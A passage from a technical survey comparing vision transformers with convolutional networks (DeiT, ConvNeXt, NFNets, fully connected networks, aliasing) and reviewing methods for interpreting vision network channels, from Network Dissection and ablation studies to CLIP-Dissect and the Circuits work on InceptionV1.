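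The trained transformers learned some of what is built into convolution. Patches that were close together, or in the same row or column, ended up with similar position embeddings. Some attention heads in the early layers drew only on nearby patches. This local attention was weaker in hybrid networks, where a ResNet processed the image before the transformer, presumably because the convolutions had already processed local information. Removing the position embeddings reduced accuracy only modestly. In a test with five labelled images per class, a ViT-Base reached 61.4% without them and 64.2% with them.

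Dosovitskiy and colleagues also compared networks by the computation used to pretrain them on JFT-300M. The smallest transformer reached 80.7% on ImageNet with 55 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), while a 50-layer ResNet reached 77.5% with 50 exaFLOPs. Near the top of the range, a transformer reached 87.1% with 1,567 exaFLOPs and a ResNet reached 87.2% with 3,306. Averaged over five datasets, the transformers needed two to four times less computation for the same accuracy. Hybrids beat pure transformers when little computation was used, but at about 1,600 exaFLOPs both reached 87.12%.

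These comparisons are careful, but they cover only particular designs. The ResNets were close to the 2015 original, apart from a newer kind of normalisation, and the subset experiments added no further measures against overfitting for the smaller subsets. Other groups soon improved the training of transformers and the design of convolutional networks.

### Better training and a convolutional teacher

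In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept ViT-Base's architecture but changed its training. Their version, DeiT, reached 83.1% accuracy using ImageNet alone, compared with 77.9% for the original at the same image resolution. The main training run took 53 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

Much of the improvement came from making the training images more varied. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and further steps distort images at random or blank out parts of them. When Touvron and colleagues changed or removed these augmentations in five ways, accuracy before the final fine-tuning at higher resolution fell from 81.8% to between 75.8% and 81.2%. Two variants with less regularisation stayed below 5%, though the team notes that unsuitable settings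 may be the cause.

A competitive transformer didn't need 300 million photographs. It still needed assumptions about images, which were now built into the training data through augmentation. Each augmentation changes an image in a way that should not change its label. Random crops, for instance, teach the model some of the insensitivity to position that a convolutional layer gets from weight sharing.

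Convolution also kept a small lead. The team trained RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network about the same size as DeiT, on the same images with a similar procedure, and it reached 82.9% accuracy against DeiT's 81.8%. When both networks were trained from scratch on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the convolutional one reached 98.0% and the transformer 97.5%. These are among the better-matched comparisons for small datasets, and the differences are far smaller than the first ViT results suggested.

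DeiT's second ingredient was distillation, in which a "student" network learns partly from the predictions of an already trained "teacher". If $p$ stands for the student's class probabilities, $y$ for the true label and $y_t$ for the teacher's top choice, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}(p, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}(p, y_t)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when $p$ assigns a high probability to the given label. DeiT also has an extra token, the distillation token, which learns to predict the teacher's label while the class token learns to predict the true one.

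The type of teacher mattered more than its accuracy. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while convolutional teachers with 81.7% and 80.0% both produced students with 82.7%. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits some of convolution's inductive bias. In support, they report that an undistilled DeiT classified 13.3% of images differently from the convolutional network, compared with 10.2% for a distilled one.

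However, we would expect the disagreement to fall, since the student was trained to copy the teacher. A simpler explanation may also be that a teacher with a different architecture makes different mistakes, so the student can learn more from it than from a copy of itself. Distinguishing these explanations would require a third kind of teacher, neither convolutional nor a ViT.

### Rebuilding a ResNet step by step

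*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) took the opposite approach and gave a convolutional network everything a transformer had except attention. It used the Swin Transformer for comparison, which limits attention to small windows and shrinks its grid of tokens in stages, as a ResNet shrinks its feature maps. Global attention requires a lot of computation for large images because it compares every token with every other. Doubling an image's width and height produces four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many pairs. Swin's windows avoid this growth but reintroduce locality.

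Liu and colleagues started from a 50-layer ResNet, changed it step by step, and trained each version on ImageNet. In the table, every accuracy for a ResNet variant except the first is an average over three runs.

| Step | Top-1 accuracy | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 4.09 |
| Modern training procedure | 78.82% | 4.09 |
| Different number of blocks per stage | 79.36% | 4.53 |
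| First layer cuts the image into 4×4 patches | 79.51% | 4.42 |
| Depthwise convolution | 78.28% | 2.35 |
| More channels | 80.50% | 5.27 |
| Blocks widen in the middle instead of narrowing | 80.64% | 4.64 |
| Depthwise layer moves to the start of the block | 79.92% | 4.07 |
| 7×7 windows instead of 3×3 | 80.57% | 4.15 |
| GELU, a smoother activation function, replaces ReLU | 80.62% | 4.15 |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.27% | 4.15 |
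| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.41% | 4.15 |
| Layer normalisation replaces batch normalisation | 81.47% | 4.46 |
| Separate layers for downsampling (ConvNeXt-T) | 81.97% | 4.49 |
| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.30% | 4.50 |

The largest gain, 2.7 points, comes from modern training, before any change to the architecture. The procedure resembles DeiT's, with most of the same augmentations and 300 passes through the data instead of 90. This gain is slightly more than half of the 5.2 points that separate the original ResNet-50 from Swin-T, so comparisons between a Swin Transformer and published ResNet figures were comparing training procedures as much as architectures.

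An ordinary convolutional filter reads every input channel, whereas a depthwise filter reads only one, so a depthwise layer combines positions but not channels. Layers of 1×1 filters then combine the channels. This makes the network more like a transformer, where attention combines positions and MLPs combine channels. Accuracy drops at this step in the table because the change also cuts computation by almost half, and it recovers once the network uses the freed computation for more channels.

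Enlarging the convolution window from 3×3 to 7×7 raised accuracy by 0.65 points, but 9×9 brought no further gain and 11×11 was slightly worse. This suggests that, for classifying ImageNet photographs, a single layer doesn't need attention's ability to reach across the whole image, as long as later layers can combine the outputs of earlier ones.

The steps depend on each other and on their order, and some differences, such as the one for GELU, are smaller than the variation between runs, so a row does not measure the value of that change in general. Liu and colleagues also point out that researchers had examined each change separately over the previous decade, but not all of them together.

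The finished ConvNeXt models did at least as well as Swin at every size tested. When trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt scored 82.1% against Swin's 81.3%, 83.1% against 83.0%, and 83.8% against 83.5% at the three sizes. ConvNeXt also led after pretraining on about 14 million images, with 85.8% against 85.2% for the medium-sized model and 86.6% against 86.3% for the large one. Pretraining on that many images should have favoured the transformer if fewer assumptions help with more data. ConvNeXt also matched or beat Swin in object detection on COCO, and it processed up to 49% more images per second on the A100, a recent GPU at the time.

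Swin also builds in locality, so the plain ViT is a stricter comparison. Liu and colleagues built versions of ConvNeXt that keep a 14×14 grid throughout, as a ViT does, and matched them to ViTs in size and computation. The small, base and large versions reached 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6% accuracy, compared with 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6% for the ViTs. The comparison is imperfect because the ViT results came from other groups' improved training procedures, but it suggests that attention has little, if any, general advantage at this scale.

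### Convolutional networks with billions of images

Fourteen million images is still far fewer than the 303 million with which ViT had done best. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, closed this gap by pretraining NFNets on JFT-4B, a collection of about 4 billion labelled images in 30,000 classes. NFNets are convolutional networks from 2021 that work without normalisation layers such as batch normalisation, and the team left their design unchanged. As they increased the computation, the error on held-out images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, the same kind of scaling law researchers had found for language models.

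The table compares their most compute-intensive pretraining run with published results for transformers. It gives computation in core hours on the TPU-v4, a Google chip for neural networks.

| Network | Type | Pretraining images | Core hours | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 4 billion | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 120,000 | 90.2% |
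| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the fine-tuning procedure brought the NFNet to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that pretrained ViTs perform better in a fair comparison, and that computation and data matter most for any sensibly designed network.

Smith and colleagues' comparison is less controlled than it looks in the table. The datasets were different releases of JFT, the transformers' accuracies come from earlier papers, and the core hours are Smith and colleagues' estimates. NFNets also run more efficiently on the TPU-v4 than on other chips. Perhaps more importantly, networks at this level differ little in ImageNet accuracy. ViT-G/14 took more than twice as much computation as ViT-g/14 and gained a quarter of a point. A tie on ImageNet at 90% is decent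 evidence against the claim that convolutional networks stop improving with scale, but weaker evidence that the two architectures are equally good in general.

All the large comparisons so far also used networks pretrained to predict labels, so they don't show which architecture does better when a network learns from captions or unlabeled images.

### Networks with neither convolution nor patches

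Even a ViT builds in some assumptions about images, because it splits them into patches and applies the same weights to each patch. Its first step is a convolution whose stride equals its window width. A fully connected network that receives the image as one long list of numbers is a stronger test of whether scale can replace such assumptions.

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) ran that test in *Scaling MLPs*. Their networks add layer normalisation and skip connections to plain fully connected layers, and take 64×64-pixel images. Without pretraining, the best one reached 75.4% on CIFAR-10 and 31.7% on ImageNet, even with augmentation and up to 5,000 passes through the data. An 18-layer ResNet reached 93.2% and 69.7%, though it had the advantage of full-resolution images.

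Pretraining on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k raised the fully connected network's accuracy to 94.2% on CIFAR-10, but only to 43.3% on ImageNet. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised ImageNet accuracy by about 8 points, to 51.5%. This large gain suggests that, even after pretraining, the network did not treat all positions alike and was less accurate on objects away from the centre.

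Augmentation mattered even more here than for DeiT. Bachmann and colleagues found that a network pretrained on all 12 million images without augmentation did worse on CIFAR-10 than one trained from scratch with augmentation. Training with augmentation also produced weights that concentrate on small regions of the image, so the network partly learned locality on its own.

The team then asked how to divide a growing budget of computation $C$ between the number of weights $P$ and the number of training examples $N$. The best division followed

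$$P \propto C^{0.35}, \qquad N \propto C^{0.65}$$

With ten times the computation, the fully connected network should have about 2.2 times as many weights and 4.5 times as many examples. Earlier work on transformers trained on text found exponents of about 0.5 each, or roughly 3.2 times as many of both. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the weak inductive bias of fully connected networks, which need extra examples to compensate.

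They conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. This is a fair conclusion for CIFAR-10, although the ResNet in the comparison had no pretraining. It is still a projection for ImageNet, where the fully connected network, after pretraining on 12 million images, scored 18 points below a small ResNet trained on only a tenth as many. ViT's success is therefore weak evidence about how networks with no built-in assumptions about images would perform.

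An older experiment, which Bachmann and colleagues cite, tested convolution as a starting point for training rather than a permanent restriction. In 2019, Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a convolutional network for a while, rewrote it as the equivalent fully connected network, and continued training with all the weights free to change. The final network performed well if the convolutional phase had lasted long enough, so convolution can help even when it is imposed only early in training.

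### Whether trained networks stay equivariant

Trained convolutional networks do not reliably respond to a shifted image almost exactly as they did to the original, nor are they reliably more consistent under shifts than transformers. This suggests that translation equivariance, which textbooks often use to explain the success of convolutional networks, is not the full explanation.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that slightly moving or rescaling an image can drastically change a network's prediction. They attributed this to architectures that violate the sampling theorem, which sets the finest pattern a grid of a given spacing can represent. Training on shifted copies didn't solve the problem, because predictions became stable under shifts only for images very similar to typical training images.

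For example, a row of pixels might contain stripes two pixels wide: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 turns this row into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the stripes shift by one pixel, to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, and the stripes disappear. Engineers call this aliasing, an error in which a pattern too fine for the new grid turns into a false, coarser one.

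The usual remedy in signal processing is to blur before discarding samples. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), by Richard Zhang, applies this to convolutional networks. Max pooling first computes the maximum at every position, then a small filter blurs the result, and then the layer drops every second value. With blur weights of ¼, ½, ¼, the striped row gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 everywhere after it (if the stripes continue beyond the edges). The largest difference between the two outputs falls from 1 to 0.25. Average pooling gave early convolutional networks some of this protection, but later designs switched to max pooling because it was more accurate.

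Blurring only reduces the error, but *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a way to remove it for shifts by whole pixels. A stride of 2 can keep either the even or the odd positions, and the method chooses between them by the size of their values. In the striped example, it would keep 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift. The guarantee covers circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other, but not camera movement, which brings new content into the picture.

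Aliasing comes from activation functions as well as downsampling. A ReLU cuts off the negative half of a smooth wave and leaves a sharp corner, which contains finer detail than the grid can hold. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) therefore also replaces the activation functions with polynomials, which create only a limited range of new frequencies. According to the paper, the resulting network is invariant even to shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

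Activation functions are common to all these architectures, so transformers should suffer from aliasing too. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how much they do. The idea is to shift an image by a tiny amount, run the network, shift the output back, and see how fast the result changes as the shift grows from zero. With $T_{tv}$ for a shift by $t$ in direction $v$, their measure is

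$$\mathcal{L}_v f(X) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} T_{-tv}\,f(T_{tv}X), \qquad \text{LEE}(f) = \mathbb{E}_X\,\frac{\lVert \mathcal{L}_v f(X)\rVert^2}{\dim f(X)}$$

The local equivariance error (LEE) is zero for a perfectly equivariant function. For class scores there is nothing to shift back, so LEE measures invariance instead. Because the derivative obeys the chain rule, it can be split into contributions from individual layers.

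Across hundreds of pretrained classifiers, transformers often had lower translation error than convolutional networks. Larger and more accurate models tended to have lower error regardless of architecture. Much of the error in the convolutional networks came from downsampling layers and activation functions, while the largest single contribution in the ViTs came from the step that cuts the image into patches. When Gruver and colleagues rotated or rescaled the images instead of shifting them, the layers of a ResNet-50 contributed to the error in almost the same proportions, which suggests that aliasing is the main cause of error in all three cases.

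The models in this survey differed in size and training, and a correlation between accuracy and equivariance doesn't establish that one causes the other. The measure also covers only very small shifts. Still, the results count against the idea that convolutional networks owe their accuracy to an unusual stability of their trained outputs. They are compatible with the argument that weight sharing saves training examples, which doesn't require the final output to be perfectly stable. (Aliasing isn't the only way in which position affects a convolutional network, since the zeros that pad its borders also reveal where the edges are.)

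### The two architectures in 2025

By 2025 most large general-purpose vision encoders, the networks that supply image features for many tasks, were transformers. Google's SigLIP 2, which learns from images paired with text, is a ViT. So is the largest version of Meta's DINOv3, which has about 7 billion weights and learns from images without labels. Meta also released ConvNeXt versions of DINOv3 for devices with limited computing power, but they aren't a matched comparison because they are much smaller and learned by imitating the large transformer.

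Convenience explains at least part of this preference. Smith and colleagues mention that a ViT can use similar components for images and other kinds of data, and Liu and colleagues expect attention to be more flexible for relating images to text. ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure these advantages, but they matter a great deal to a company that builds one model for both images and text.

Convolution has remained stronger where data or computing time is limited. In medical segmentation, where a dataset may contain only a few hundred annotated scans, nnU-Net, a convolutional system that adapts its settings to each dataset, remained a standard choice. Its developers reported in 2024 that convolutional designs remained competitive with newer ones given comparable training and computing resources. Real-time object detection was largely convolutional for years, but convolution's lead there has become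 less clear. YOLOv12, a 2025 member of the best-known family of fast detectors, makes attention central to its design, and RF-DETR, another fast detector from 2025, extracts its features with a ViT.

Many networks use both convolution and attention. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes one such network and reports 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on 3 billion images, slightly more than ViT-G/14 with the same dataset. Mixed networks have also become common on phones, where computing power is limited. Google's Gemma 3n, a 2025 language model for mobile devices that also accepts images, uses an encoder from the MobileNet family, which began as purely convolutional and now includes attention layers.

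## Network Dissection: labelling the channels of convolutional layers

Convolution made trained networks easier to examine because researchers can enlarge a channel's feature map and lay it over the input image to see roughly where the filter responded. A neuron in AlexNet's fully connected layers outputs a single number per image, which doesn't show where in the image it responded. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used feature maps to label channels automatically, scoring each channel as if it were a segmentation model for one kind of thing.

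### From feature map to label

The method needs images already labelled with concepts. Bau and colleagues merged several datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image.

They ran every Broden image through the network and recorded each channel's feature maps. For channel $k$ they then found the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. Next they enlarged each feature map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages. The pixels that reach $T_k$ form the channel's mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the channel's score for that concept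 is the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts pixels in both masks and the denominator counts pixels in at least one. The sums include only images with labels in the same category as $c$, such as textures. The channel's label is the concept with the highest score, and the channel counts as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04. To compare layers, Bau and colleagues counted unique detectors, the different concepts that at least one channel in a layer detects.

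For a small example, take a strip of five pixels and a feature map with two cells, centred on the first and last pixels, with activations of 0 and 8. Interpolation gives the five pixels values of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the threshold is 5, the mask covers the last two pixels. If the last three pixels show a lamp, the intersection is 2 and the union is 3. In a second strip, a lamp covers three pixels but the channel stays below 5, so this strip adds nothing to the intersection and 3 to the union. The score over both strips is 2/6, or 0.33, and the channel is a lamp detector unless another concept scores higher.

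A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since two masks of equal size reach it when only about 8% of each overlaps with the other. But the activation threshold keeps scores low. A channel that highlights 0.5% of all pixels scores only 0.1 on a concept that covers 5%, even if every highlighted pixel lies on the concept. A low score may therefore mean that the channel is imprecise, or that it highlights only a small part of a large object. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

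### What the labels showed

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgment, using an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene from the Places dataset. Crowd workers saw the image patches that activated a channel most and decided whether a phrase described them. The table combines these results with a breakdown by concept type from an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). The counts are for channels that people could describe consistently.

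| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable channels | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scenes | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
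| Automatic labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the early layers, and objects dominate the late ones. The automatic labels are also best in the last layer, where 71% of the labels for the 194 interpretable channels were acceptable. The method therefore found an acceptable label for only about 138 of that layer's 256 channels.

ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet (in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly), VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking partly reflects size, since the last layer of the 152-layer ResNet has 2,048 channels and AlexNet's has 256. VGG had the most unique detectors as a share of all channels. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, probably because recognising a scene involves recognising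 several objects in it. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour in grey images had almost no colour detectors, because it never received colour as input.

Object detectors began to appear early in AlexNet's training, after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or slightly more than one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. Some channels changed concept during training. Zhou and colleagues describe one that switched from detecting roads to detecting cars, and another that switched from roads to aeroplanes. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 channels in the last layer kept their concept, while one of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

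The scene networks were trained without object labels. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene and found a channel that matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09. They tested the channel on ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen. A threshold on its peak activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so a channel with a low IoU can still be a fairly good detector.

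### Rotating the channels

Perhaps the individual channels are nothing special, and any mixture of them would match concepts equally well. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had claimed this in 2013. To test it, Bau and colleagues took the 256 activations at each position of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, $f(x)$, and multiplied them by a random rotation $Q$. With just two channels, one for lamps and one for beds, a 45-degree rotation would give one mixture that responds to both and another that responds to the difference between them. The rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network, $g$, can reverse it first:

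$$g(Q^\top Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, so the original channels match human concepts unusually well. The network could be about as accurate without this alignment, since AlexNet's fully connected layers reached 51.7% accuracy when Zhou and colleagues retrained them on rotated activations, compared with 51.9% on the originals. ReLU may explain part of the alignment because it acts on each channel separately, which distinguishes channels from other directions in activation space, but the experiment did not test this.

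Batch normalisation had a similar effect to rotation. When Bau and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of AlexNet, accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of interpretable channels fell considerably. They suspect that putting all channels on a common scale makes it easier for training to rotate the representation away from the individual channels. This is a conjecture, and the effect is clearly not absolute, because ResNet uses batch normalisation throughout and still had the most unique detectors. (Training only the batch normalisation weights is a separate experiment, covered later.)

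### Whether the network uses its labelled channels

A channel may match beds without affecting any decision. The usual test is ablation, which means setting the channel's output to zero and measuring the change in accuracy. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to ask whether channels that strongly prefer one class matter more than others. They measured the preference with a selectivity index,

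$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's mean activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean over all other classes. A channel that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 elsewhere scores 0.5.

A channel's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to its importance. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, ablating the more selective channels tended to do less damage (a rank correlation of −0.428), mainly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, ablating selective channels was no more harmful than ablating the rest. Batch normalisation also lowered selectivity while increasing the information that each channel carried about the classes in general. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining networks through highly selective units might be misleading. But they measured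 preference for a class, not for a concept, and note that their results may not extend to concepts. For example, a tree detector that responds to dozens of outdoor scenes would score low on their measure.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. When they ablated a bed detector in an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, ablating that channel alone lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Choosing the worst-hit class for each channel exaggerates the damage, but ablating random directions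 did less damage by the same measure.

In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues tested the labels more directly by training a simple classifier to predict, from a channel's IoU scores, which of the 365 classes would lose the most accuracy if the channel were removed. The classifier was right for 38.7% of channels in networks it had not been trained on, so the scores contain some information about a channel's role.

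Bau and colleagues extended the ablations to groups of channels in 2020. They ranked the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one impaired recognition of a given class. The four most important channels for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Channels removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
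| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Across classes, removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to guessing. This is strong evidence that a trained network relies on a few channels for each class, but weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because the team chose the channels by their effect on accuracy and looked at the labels afterwards.

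Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn such channels. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises the average selectivity index. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, the penalty reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer ResNet lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

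The penalty might have moved selectivity from single channels into mixtures of channels, as in the rotation experiment. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these had become less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where selectivity changed little. This exception matters for Network Dissection because object detectors are most common in the last layers.

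Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found a similar division in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, which followed a 50-layer ResNet as it trained on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the data and then fell. Suppressing it from the start harmed the final network, but suppressing it from the fifth pass on made little difference. In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high, and throughout training, removing selective channels did more damage than removing random ones.

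The two sides of the dispute mostly measured different things. Class-selective channels are unnecessary for good overall accuracy, at least in the networks tested, but a normally trained network can depend on particular channels to recognise particular classes. A channel's label is most likely to help explain a decision if the channel is in a late layer and ablation confirms its effect.

### What a label leaves open

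Even a correct label does not show how later layers use the channel. Zhou and colleagues found a channel that responded to trade signs on a white background, and ablating it hurt recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Few people would guess all three from the channel's label. Later layers can also use a channel as evidence against a class, and in AlexNet and VGG they can weight it differently at each position.

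The label also ignores nearly all of the channel's activity. AlexNet's last feature maps have 169 positions, so a threshold that keeps the top 0.5% selects less than one position per image on average. The next layer also receives the values below the threshold, and small activations at many positions may add up to a large effect. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a later method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, addresses this by dividing a channel's activations into five ranges and explaining each separately. Its predecessor, Compositional Explanations, allows labels such as "cat OR dog", which suit polysemantic channels better than a single word does.

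The labels are also limited to the concepts in Broden. A channel in AlexNet's fourth layer that people described as a window detector received the label "chequered", because that texture matched it best among those concepts. A channel without a label may still detect something a person would recognise, if Broden lacks that concept.

A detector for a concept also does not account for everything the network does with that concept. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found a channel that was usually more active when the picture contained a large window, but the network also generated large windows while that channel was inactive. Other channels could presumably produce them.

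### Labels from language and vision-language models

Later methods removed the need for hand-marked pixels. In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced Broden's annotations with the output of a segmentation model that covered 1,825 concepts but made many errors. MILAN (2022) trained a small language model on human descriptions of the image regions that most activate a unit, so that it could describe new units in free text.

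*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without pixel labels or extra training. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors and give matching pairs similar vectors. The method calculates how well each of thousands of words fits each image in a collection, and records the unit's mean activation on every image. It then picks the word whose fit varies across the images most similarly to the unit's activation. The best similarity measure gives more weight to images that activate the unit strongly. Labelling five layers of a 50-layer ResNet took four minutes.

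Hidden channels have no known correct labels, so Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on output units, whose correct label is the class name. For a network trained on scenes, CLIP-Dissect named 58.1% of these units exactly, compared with 43.8% for Network Dissection with the same vocabulary. Human raters judged 65.5% of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units to be a good match. Output units are probably an easy case, since each is trained to represent one nameable class.

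CLIP-Dissect averages each feature map into a single number per image, so it doesn't need a convolutional grid and also works on vision transformers. But averaging discards where in the image the unit responded. A channel that responds to bedroom wallpaper and one that responds to beds could both receive the label "bedroom", whereas Network Dissection could distinguish them if its vocabulary included both concepts.

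By 2026, labelling methods used large language models and covered both convolutional networks and transformers. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to refine labels over several rounds, without any training, and applies this to convolutional networks, a ViT-Base and DINOv3. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses vision-language models with up to 38 billion weights to propose labels, and gives them contrasting example images to make the labels more specific. It labels ResNet channels and also features that sparse autoencoders find in CLIP models. These features are directions across many units, so they don't depend on single channels being meaningful. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* that most research on the inside of vision networks still concentrates on the top layers, because those layers are the most likely to contain concepts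 that people can name.

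## InceptionV1: reading circuits from convolutional weights

In 2020 and 2021 a team at the AI company OpenAI went beyond labelling channels and studied the weights of one network, InceptionV1, to find out how it computes each channel and how later layers use the result. Their articles appeared as a series called Circuits in Distill, an online journal, which presented the series as early-stage exploratory research. The aim was to go through the network's roughly 10,000 neurons one at a time, along with the connections between them. (The team used the word "neuron" for a channel.)

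*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the series with three claims. The first is that networks consist of features that people can understand, where a feature is a direction in a layer's activation space, often a single channel. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. The team called all three claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

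### Making an image that activates a channel

The weight between two channels means little to a reader who doesn't know what either channel responds to. The team's usual first step was feature visualisation, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat as an optimisation problem. The network's weights stay fixed, and the pixels change instead. If $f(x)$ is the activation of a channel on image $x$, added up over all positions, the goal is

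$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

The search starts from random noise and repeatedly takes a small step $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\nabla_x f(x_t)$$

Among inputs with the same sum of squared pixel values, a single linear filter at one position responds most to a copy of its own weights, so the optimal image is a picture of the kernel. The weights of a channel in a deeper layer contain no such picture, so the optimisation has to construct one.

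Done naively, this produces noise. The image fills with fine patterns that activate the channel strongly but never occur in photographs. Strides and pooling seem to be part of the cause, because they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* describes three kinds of remedy:

- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, but they suppress real edges along with the noise.
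- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that another model considers realistic. These look best, but it is hard to tell what came from the network under study and what from the other model.

Photographs that activate a channel are easier to collect, but they show both what causes the activation and what merely appears alongside it. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) gives the example of a channel that fires for photographs of dog heads. It might be a snout detector with a large receptive field. The optimised image contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as in a head, which suggests the channel responds to the combination.

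A single optimised image can also show only part of what a channel responds to. For one channel in a middle layer, the image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images at once, adding a term that penalises similarity between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs supported this broader reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

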